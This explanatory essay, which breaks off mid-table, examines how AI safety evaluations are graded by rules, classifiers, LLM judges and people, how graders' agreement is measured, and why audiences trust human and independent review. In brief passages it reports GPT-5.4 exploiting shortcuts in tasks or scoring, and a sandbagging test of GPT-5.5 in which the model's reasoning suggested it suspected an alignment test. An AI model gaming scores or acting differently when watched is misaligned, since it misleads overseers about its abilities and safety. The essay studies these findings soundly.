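# Why human judgments persuade audiences of AI risk evaluations more than automated grading

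## How safety tests of AI are graded, and who reads the grades

A safety test of an artificial intelligence model, which practitioners call an evaluation, scores the model's responses to a set of prepared inputs. Most current tests concern large language models, which produce text and, when they have access to tools, act on a computer. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. A single test may yield thousands of answers. People can grade them, but an automated grader, meaning any software that scores a model's output without a person, often grades most of them. Whether human grading makes a finding more accurate is a separate question from whether it makes regulators, developers and the public more likely to believe it.

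### From prompt to published figure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a typical case. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anthropic announced the successors in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The test measures how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic uses prompts that are harmful or clearly break its usage policy, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model answers each prompt once, without the commercial product's extra safeguards. A grader then decides whether the answer helped with the harm. The result depends on the rubric, the written criteria for scoring an answer, and on how strictly the grader applies it. Anthropic chose strict grading. In one exchange, the model declined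 to name an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. Many answers of this sort actively discouraged drug use, but the grader still flagged them for their procedural detail. In the passage that reports the result, Anthropic explains how strict the grading was, but not who or what did it.

The aggregate score is the share of prompts whose answers did not help with the harm. The bare model scored 94.67%, give or take 0.73 points, and the model with the standing instructions that Anthropic's chat site adds scored 99.53%. The summary at the front of the card describes the result in words, stating that the model gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Anthropic's policy experts afterwards read transcripts from this test and from longer conversations, and judged the model comparable to its predecessor, Mythos 5, in most policy areas. Yet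 Mythos 5 had scored 97.09%, so the share of failing answers had risen from about 2.9% to 5.3%. Both statements can be true, since a decline in a few areas lowers the total even if the other areas are unchanged. Still, a reader who remembers the score will think less well of the model than one who remembers the experts' judgment.

The figure also depends on the version of the test. In its July 2026 card for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 98.51% on the chat site. In September the same model scored 99.54%, with about two thirds fewer failures. The company attributes such differences to routine updates of the evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should not in general compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

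### Four kinds of grader

A fixed rule is ordinary code that checks whether an answer contains a certain phrase or matches the key to a multiple-choice question, or whether an agent (a model that acts through tools) has left the computer in a certain state. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an attacking model tries to get the tested model to encrypt a victim's files, and an automated check confirms whether the files are encrypted. Such a check takes almost no time or money and gives the same result on every run. In its guidance for developers, Anthropic calls this "by far the best grading method" where a test allows for it. Many tests do not, because a rule accepts only the solutions that its author foresaw. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had to book a flight and failed the test as written because it found a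 loophole in the booking policy that left the customer better off.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort outputs into set classes, such as safe and unsafe. Classifiers are fast and cheap enough for live use, and Anthropic uses them to guard against biological misuse in real time. Evaluators who need to sort large numbers of answers can use a ready-made classifier, but they then also adopt its developers' definition of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that draw on retrieved documents, compared three ready-made classifiers. LlamaGuard flagged answers less often than WildGuard and ShieldGemma did, and ShieldGemma flagged few answers about cyberattacks and financial crime but many about chemical and radiological weapons.

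An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the question, the answer and a rubric, and returns a score. It usually grades free text, where many different answers may be right. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* prints the instructions they used at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The judge must reason step by step, treat the marking guidance as exhaustive, and then choose between "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" and "no answer". There is no sharp line between judges and classifiers. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a language model that classifies content against whatever policy the user supplies, and that model could reasonably be called either.

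People can grade almost anything, but they are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared people without special expertise with an automated grader, GPT-4.1. Grading 47 school essays took a person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took 10 seconds and cost $0.19 at July 2025 prices. Grading 48 answers about biology took a person four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. RAND paid its graders a generous $60 an hour, but even at crowd-work rates the essays would cost about $80, more than 400 times as much as with GPT-4.1. These figures exclude the cost of the expert grades that the researchers used to check both the people and GPT-4.1. Where no such grades exist, someone has to pay for them first.

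Administrative assistants graded the essays in that comparison, and research assistants with at most introductory biology graded the biology answers. An expert grader has professional knowledge of the field that the test covers, like the three biologists with doctorates who had graded the biology answers beforehand. GPT-4.1 came at least as close to the experts' grades as the non-experts did, but this was only a pilot, with three non-experts per test. Anyone who claims that people grade better than machines therefore has to specify which people. Replacing an LLM judge with crowd workers may not improve accuracy, but bringing in virologists for a virology test may improve it a good deal. Experts also make mistakes, so Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that several of them grade the same answers. Disagreement can reveal a careless grader or unclear guidance.

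### Measuring agreement between graders

To find out whether an automated grader can stand in for people, evaluators let both grade the same answers and compare the labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which the two give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. As a rough guide, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement among human annotators, and 0.80 as the minimum in many texts.

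An invented example shows how much raw agreement and kappa can differ. People and an LLM judge grade the same 1,000 answers. Each marks 20 as unsafe, but only five answers are on both lists. They therefore disagree about 30 answers, 15 marked unsafe only by the people and 15 only by the judge, and agree about the other 970, so raw agreement is 97%. The probability that both would choose "unsafe" by chance is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the probability that both would choose "safe" is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Pₑ is the sum, 0.9608, and kappa is 0.0092 / 0.0392, or about 0.23.

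A useless judge that marked every answer safe would have higher raw agreement, at 98%, but a kappa of 0. If half of the answers had been unsafe, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94. The people and the judge in the example both rated 2% of answers unsafe. Anyone who compared only these two published rates would conclude that the judge works perfectly, although it missed 15 of the 20 answers that people thought unsafe (a sensitivity of 25%).

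Unsafe answers are rare in many tests of current models. On Anthropic's chat site, Fable 5.1 failed on fewer than five prompts in a thousand. Researchers draw different conclusions about how to use kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on such imbalanced data. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns answers to users with signs of psychosis, relied on kappa because it copes with imbalance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reported raw agreement, because imbalance can lower kappa even when judges nearly always agree. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, some kappa values fell slightly below zero because of this imbalance.

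Both positions have some merit. Kappa rightly discounts agreement on the many answers that anybody would call safe, but this makes it depend on a handful of difficult ones. If the judge in the invented example had agreed with the people on eight unsafe answers instead of five, kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.39, while raw agreement would have risen only from 97% to 97.6%. Readers don't have to guess when a report gives both measures and the underlying counts.

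Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa but can handle more than two graders and missing data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the invented example, alpha is practically the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when grades have an order, because it can treat small errors as less serious than large ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer it for this reason, because a judge that grades a correct answer as partially correct has made a smaller error than one that grades it as incorrect.

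Two further measures apply to scores on a numerical scale. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between the graders or noise. The version that measures absolute agreement drops if one grader is consistently harsher than the other. Rank correlation is unaffected by consistent harshness because it measures only whether both graders put the answers in the same order. If a person scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the rank correlation is perfect even though they gave no answer the same score. The judge's scores could help a developer pick the safer of two models, but they could not show whether a model stays below a fixed limit.

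### What "human judgment" can mean

All of these measures require a fair number of items that two graders have both scored, and some of what is called human judgment does not meet that condition.

Sometimes people grade every item. Three people graded each of the 596 answers to harmful requests in HarmBench, one of the datasets in the RAND study. More often people check a sample. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it too expensive and slow to have experts grade everything, so for each new AI system they typically had experts grade 50 answers per evaluation and compared the automated grader's results with theirs. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, people reviewed 5% of the material. People may also write an overall verdict on risk. Anthropic's staff concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the rare specialists needed for a novel biological or chemical weapon.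 They based this on automated scores, ratings by outside and in-house experts, and their own estimate of the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment.

The evidence for the value of human judgment depends on what people grade. Where people grade every item, researchers can compare their grades with those of other people or of a machine. Where people check a sample, its size and how it was chosen matter as much as the checkers' skill. Fifty answers may be plenty for a test of scientific knowledge, in which right and wrong answers are both common. But if five answers per thousand are harmful, a random sample of 50 would contain no harmful answers nearly four times out of five, and could reveal very little about what the automated grader misses. An overall verdict comes once per model and has no answer key, so nobody can compute a kappa for it. Readers can examine the reasoning behind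 the verdict and wait to see whether events support it. Overall verdicts are also no longer purely human. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a review by Claude follows the company's own assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

### Audiences, credibility and legitimacy

Regulators read findings as evidence that a developer has met its obligations. Anthropic, for example, maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and that framework includes input from outside testers. Governments also commission their own tests. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it very helpful to agree in detail with the recipients of their results, before any answers were graded, on which group of people to compare the model with, because that choice determines whether the recipients will find a high score alarming.

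Within companies, the people who decide on a release make it conditional on the findings. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes frameworks under which a developer may continue to scale up a model only if it passes certain tests. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block even the internal use of GPT-6 Astra. The people making these decisions can usually go back to the transcripts when a number looks odd.

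Journalists and the public are in a weaker position because they have little opportunity to inspect the grading. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, focuses on what has changed since earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026), published on the technology site eWeek one day after OpenAI's card appeared, opens with an "uncomfortable tradeoff" between better alignment and less insight into the model's written reasoning. People who learn of a finding from such coverage may use it to form an opinion of a company, or of AI in general.

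An audience judges a finding by its credibility and its legitimacy. Credibility is how far the audience believes the finding, and legitimacy is how far it accepts that someone entitled to reach the finding did so properly. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 in-house. A reader may well believe the figure of 94.67%, especially because it is lower than the figures for the four earlier models in the same table, and companies have little reason to invent bad news about their products. The same reader may insist that no company should grade its own product, and so consider the finding credible but not legitimate.

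Conversely, readers may have no objection to the procedure and still not know what to believe. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts how much the model would help in developing a weapon, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third expert scored it 0 out of 4.

In practice the two components tend to change together. Anthropic reports that METR, an independent organisation, tested the model's ability to automate AI research and reached findings consistent with the company's own. METR's agreement is additional evidence, because a second team might have found something else. It also weakens the complaint that only the seller has tested the model. If a reader then trusts the conclusion more, either may be the reason, and the increase in trust alone is not enough to tell which.

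## What rules, standards and developers' reports ask of human and automated grading

If regulators and developers believe human-graded findings more readily, their documents should show it. Laws could require human graders, standards could demand less proof from them, and developers could use them for the most important findings. The documents do show a preference for people, but a narrow one. Automated graders are judged by how well they match human graders, but hardly any rule requires a developer to have a person grade a safety test.

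### A standard for reporting chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the authors work for organisations that test models or study AI policy, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the drafts. The standard has 28 criteria, and a developer's report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The score measures only how well the report describes the test, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough description of a poor test.

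Six of the criteria concern the grading of open-ended answers, three for grading by people and three for grading by a model. Meeting the minimum is worth half a point, and the additions are worth the rest.

| | When people grade | When a model grades |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | Minimum: qualifications and affiliations. Full credit: also the number of graders and how the developer recruited them | Minimum: the base model. Full credit: also any fine-tuning or other changes |
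| The process | Minimum: the content of the instructions, and whether graders worked blind. Full credit: also the number of graders per answer and how they settled disagreements | Minimum: the content of the instructions, and how the model judged the answers. Full credit: also an example prompt, and how the developer combined repeated grades |
| The check | Minimum: whether the graders largely agreed with one another. Full credit: a statistic such as Cohen's kappa | Minimum: whether the developer compared the grades with those of human experts, of another automated grader, or of nobody. Full credit: a statistic of agreement, and whether the comparison covered all answers or a sample |

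The requirements are about equally demanding for human graders and models, but the checks differ. Human graders only have to agree with one another, and no criterion requires comparing them with a machine. A model has to agree with another grader, and McCaslin and colleagues clearly have experts in mind. They call human expert grading "often the most credible way of grading test performance on complicated tasks", but note that it takes a lot of time and money.

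They don't defend this remark, which only leads up to the point about cost. "Credible" could mean that readers do believe expert grades or that they have good reason to. The authors probably mean the latter, since the passage is about errors in automated grading. If so, the remark is evidence of what a group of specialists thinks audiences ought to believe, and weaker evidence of what audiences do believe.

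The standard also does not require experts. A developer may validate one automated grader against another, or skip validation and still earn the full point by briefly explaining why. A one-sentence explanation, such as that hiring microbiologists costs too much, would seem to suffice.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with an invented example of excellent reporting. In the example for human grading, three experts grade each question without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the answer. Even in this example, the experts give different scores on 23% of the questions. They discuss each of those for 15 minutes and exclude 7% of the responses because they cannot reach a consensus.

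In the example of automated grading, three microbiologists with doctorates regrade a random 192 of the 1,920 answers, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. Rank correlation ignores consistent harshness, so an automated grader that gave every answer too few points could still reach 0.8 while making a dangerous model look less capable than it is. Other statistics would also be acceptable, but a developer who followed this example exactly could miss that error, which matters most in a weapons test.

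When a task has no answer key, human judgment may be the only reference researchers have. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig, Joren and Benton kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers had reported strong confidence and tended to agree. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time.

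Guessing would score about 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. A test that uses human judgment as the truth, as this one does, can also show only that a model matches people or falls short of them, not that it is better. If a model saw a flaw that the researchers had overlooked, its answer would count as a mistake.

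### What the law requires

The European Union's rules for the most capable models are stricter about requiring external evaluators than about requiring human graders. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of such models to assess "systemic" risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers can meet this obligation by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose provisions on risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to running their own tests.

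A developer does not have to bring in outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer cannot find adequately qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must count the missing outside test as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

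Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to be independent, with significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience in testing models. They also need proper information security and must agree to keep confidential any commercial secrets they have access to. The appendix doesn't specify who or what should grade the answers, so an outside organisation could apparently have an LLM judge grade every answer and still comply, provided its test was valid and reproducible.

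Automated scores can help a developer avoid outside evaluation. To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of its capabilities, which software commonly grades. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other reason to think the risk has grown. Still, a faulty automated grade could keep out the experts who might have caught the error.

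The Commission does rank automated testing lower in one passage. Between full assessments, signatories carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that need not meet the strict requirements. But full assessments can also use automated testing, since the suggested methods include question sets and benchmarks as well as adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps human users.

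European law does require human involvement in some decisions that affect individuals. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, people have a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation, but in the first two cases the person can still demand that a human intervene. The Digital Services Act of 2022 has a comparable rule for online platforms. A platform may remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint.

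A safety test score isn't a decision about an individual, so these provisions don't require developers to have people grade the test. They do suggest that European legislators see human involvement as part of a fair procedure, and so as a matter of legitimacy. Neither provision requires the person involved to be more accurate than the software.

American rule-makers were more concerned with reliability when they considered machine-generated evidence in court. Draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, covers machine output that a party presents without an expert witness. A judge could admit such output only if it passed the test for expert testimony: it must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. Under such a rule,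 an LLM judge's grades would have to pass the same test as a microbiologist's opinion. The draft would not require a person to endorse the grades, but a party could not avoid the test by presenting them without an expert.

### What developers ask for and what they do

When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that "someone built", according to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), guidance the company published in November. The guidance adds that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". These tests check whether the model did the right thing in response to a given input, such as a user's question about the appropriate dose of a drug. The right answer may depend on who is asking and why, so the response is harder to grade than the answer to a chemistry problem.

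Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* is more specific about graders. The company wrote it for researchers interested in a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing. It advises them to calibrate their automated graders against human experts' labels, report the agreement, and read a sample of transcripts themselves. It also recommends help from clinicians and other specialists, especially with borderline cases. Anthropic lists "No human validation" and "Circular AI-as-judge", where a model grades itself or related models, among the common faults.

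Anthropic doesn't always apply these standards to its own internal tools. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversations right after each response. They compared these ratings with those of a stronger classifier, a language model instructed to look for potential harm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

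Both percentages are calculated as if the classifier were always right. If the classifier overlooks some kind of misuse, Claude can overlook it too without lowering its score. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the classifier and the company's other methods do miss some misuse. This reliance on the classifier matters less here than it would in a published safety claim, because each rating includes a priority for human review. A wrong flag takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a reviewer may never see a missed conversation.

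Commercial developers outside the laboratories have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's guide to testing agents mentions Descript, whose agent helps users edit videos. Descript's team first graded results by hand, then switched to LLM judges. The team still writes the criteria, and people periodically recalibrate the judges. Anthropic recommends a similar division of work to grant applicants.

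Safety reports, such as Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, contain a similar division of labour, but they don't always identify the graders. The card's passage on refusals doesn't specify whether a person or a model did the grading. It would therefore fail STREAM's most basic criterion for graders, although that standard applies only to chemical and biological tests.

McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as their example of automated grading in biology. OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions in a public test about laboratory protocols with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A fixed rule can't grade open-ended answers, so developers who make their tests more realistic in this way create more of the grading work for which experts seem most credible and are most expensive.

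OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), discusses mistakes in scores more than who assigns them. It recommends that reports state the exact claim, the system tested, the budget, and how the evaluators looked for distortions. It also recommends that evaluators review samples every time they run a test, but doesn't specify that people must do the reviewing.

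METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

In this case human review changed the finding by more than a factor of two, so readers had a good reason to prefer the reviewed figure. But someone had to decide which shortcuts counted as cheating, and a stricter or more lenient reviewer might have reached a different number. So OpenAI asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

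A second review can be valuable whether a person or software does it. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But a review of its written reasoning then found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the control samples. The result therefore deserves more caution, although OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether people or software read the reasoning.

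### Humanity, expertise and independence

An audience that trusts "human review" may do so because the reviewer is human, an expert, or independent of the company that sells the model. These qualities often occur together because developers who want to reassure the public tend to bring in outside specialists.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) treats expertise and independence as separate requirements. Evaluators need to know how to assess advanced models and how such assessments can go wrong. They should also hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic doesn't list being human as a requirement, presumably because it assumed evaluators would be human.

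Evaluators can have some of the three qualities of being human, expert and independent without having all of them. A crowd worker who grades essays for a developer is human but neither expert nor independent. A virologist on the developer's staff is a human expert but not independent. An outside institute that scores a model with an LLM judge is independent and perhaps expert, but no person reads most of the answers.

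Human expertise does not guarantee reliable judgment. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the tobacco industry promoted smoking as safe for decades, using flawed research and selective funding of sympathetic scientists. Many of those scientists were properly qualified, but they lacked independence, and better credentials would only have made them more misleading.

The complaint about circular grading is also about independence. Anthropic warns against having a model grade related models because the judge may share the faults of the model under test. The concern resembles the one about a company grading its own product. Anthropic's guidance suggests using a different language model as the judge, which may reduce the problem without human graders. A developer that replaced the LLM judge with its own employees would have human graders but would still have a conflict of interest.

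External reviewers can also be more or less independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the company's August 2026 assessment on METR's behalf. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers disclosed all this, but a cautious reader may still wonder whether Anthropic would have let a harsher review be published.

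The EU's code is firmer on this point for tests of models already on the market. Signatories may not normally delay or block an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. These protections don't cover every outside review of a company's documents, but they show that legal texts can specify independence in some detail, even though such texts barely address the choice between human and automated graders.

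In September 2026, several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the plan and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. It also warns that the plan may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, notes doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Having people grade every answer would not resolve either doubt.

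### Two estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development under human supervision in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which belonged to the same family as the model they were rating. The company therefore did the work, supplied the raters and published the result. By the standards Anthropic sets for its grant applicants, the estimate is circular unless people checked a sample of the ratings.

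Two months later METR, an outside organisation, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how quickly the company's models were improving and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

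The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

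METR's people started from benchmark scores and used Anthropic's models mostly to help analyse data, so it is too simple to call one estimate automated and the other human. They themselves decided which figures to trust, how to explain the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, and how much of the change to attribute to AI. These decisions are more like an overall judgment of risk than like grading test answers.

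The two estimates also measure different things. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without doubling the pace of progress if those projects were minor, and it could double the pace while people led every project. METR's figure therefore neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's 26%, and a reader who found METR more convincing would be comparing the sources rather than the numbers.

The public also could not check the more independent estimate in full. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say which important evidence it could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both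 sides remained quite uncertain. Readers of the public version have to rely on METR's account of what the missing evidence contained and how to interpret it.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for dangerous details in weapons tests. The developer leaves them out of the public report, shows them to an independent party, and publishes a statement from that party. The public's trust in the finding then depends on its trust in the independent party. A human expert employed by Anthropic could have read the same evidence and written the same conclusion, but the public would have had much less reason to trust it.

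In a closer comparison, people wrote both accounts and the figures nearly match. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

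Both descriptions of 1.97 are correct, but they leave different impressions. The distinction also mattered for the company's obligations. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People wrote both accounts, and those who wrote Anthropic's August report presumably knew the subject at least as well as METR did. METR's blunter wording is therefore more likely due to its independence than to human authorship or expertise.

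The first press coverage emphasized whether the finding came from an independent group and whether anyone else could check it. AP (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". Bot Mutiny and Brinsa also reported METR's conclusion, but both mentioned the redactions in their headlines, and Brinsa complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. These three articles are a small sample of an audience.

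## Experiments and surveys on how people receive verdicts from persons and machines

Researchers can test whether readers care who graded a finding by keeping the verdict the same and changing only the description of who reached it. The press coverage of METR's assessment cannot settle this, because METR's account differed from Anthropic's in author, method and result. Nobody appears to have published an AI safety experiment in which some readers learn that experts graded a test and others learn that an LLM judge did. The nearest experiments concern loans, bank audits, social media posts and government decisions, so they apply to AI safety only by analogy.

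The literature contains two opposite findings. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's judgment less weight than a person's when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented it in 2015 among people forecasting students' performance. Participants preferred their own forecasts, or another person's, even after feedback that the algorithm's were consistently better. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it supposedly comes from an algorithm. The standard reference is a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that this paper found people preferred advice from AI to advice from other people.

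### Identical loan assessments from an analyst and a model

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) came close to the ideal design. The 179 people who finished the experiment were American workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of ten loan applicants, with a prediction of how likely each one was to repay. Some participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions, and others that a "statistical model" had. Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and then rated the prediction.

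The experiment also varied whom the errors affected. Every participant saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones, all of them warnings about applicants who did repay. The errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, and all four of the women who had repaid, but no men, in the biased version. Combining the two sources with the two patterns of error made four groups, a 2 × 2 design.

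The table compares the model's ratings with the analyst's. The unit is Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, and a negative figure means the model did worse.

| Question | Overall rating at the end | Average rating during the task | Change after a biased first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.71 |
| Fairness | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.43 |
| Interpretability | −0.41 | −0.31 (not significant) | −0.85 |
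| Suitability for real decisions | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.46 |

These effects are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.33 means that a random participant who saw the analyst would give a higher fairness rating than one who saw the model about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. A sample of 179 people is too small to rank effects of this size. At the end of the task, the model's disadvantage was largest on whether a bank should use it and smallest on accuracy, which would fit the idea that the label affects legitimacy more than credibility, but the order was different during the task.

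Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally until they saw a mistake. Ratings of both then fell, but the model's fell more.

Mok and colleagues also conclude that biased errors widen the gap. Participants marked the model down significantly more than the analyst on all four questions after a biased first error, but the differences were not significant after an unbiased one. With about 45 people in each group, though, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the unbiased error may also have hurt the model's ratings more than the analyst's.

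The participants' written comments were mixed. About a quarter of those the researchers could classify praised the analyst, compared with 6% for the model, and two people who had seen the analyst reject every creditworthy woman called the analyst fair. But participants complained about poor performance more often after seeing the analyst (32%) than after seeing the model (24%).

If readers of safety reports behave the same way, disclosing errors could hurt developers who use automated graders more than those who use human graders. Developers who follow the STREAM standard publish how often an LLM judge disagrees with experts. A reader who learns of a 10% error rate may hold it against the judge more than against a panel of microbiologists with the same record, while a reader who learns nothing about errors may trust both. However, the participants in this experiment watched individual mistakes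 happen, and a percentage in a table may not have the same effect.

### Auditors who hear bad news from an AI system

Auditors resemble regulators more than crowd workers do. They compare a company's account of itself with contrary evidence, and regulators criticise them when they are too lenient. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors respond differently to contrary evidence from a human specialist than to contrary evidence from an AI system. An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with four years of experience on average.

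The auditors worked on a fictional bank that had set money aside for loans that might go bad. Their own firm calculated that the bank had set aside too little and had therefore overstated its earnings by $28 million. One group read that the firm's valuation specialists had supplied this evidence, and the other that the firm's AI system, called Amadeus, had. Both descriptions used the same words about accuracy and reliability. The bank defended its figure. In one version it had applied detailed market data in a uniform way, and in the other it had relied on the judgment of its loan officers. Each auditor then proposed a correction, on average as follows:

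| The bank's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
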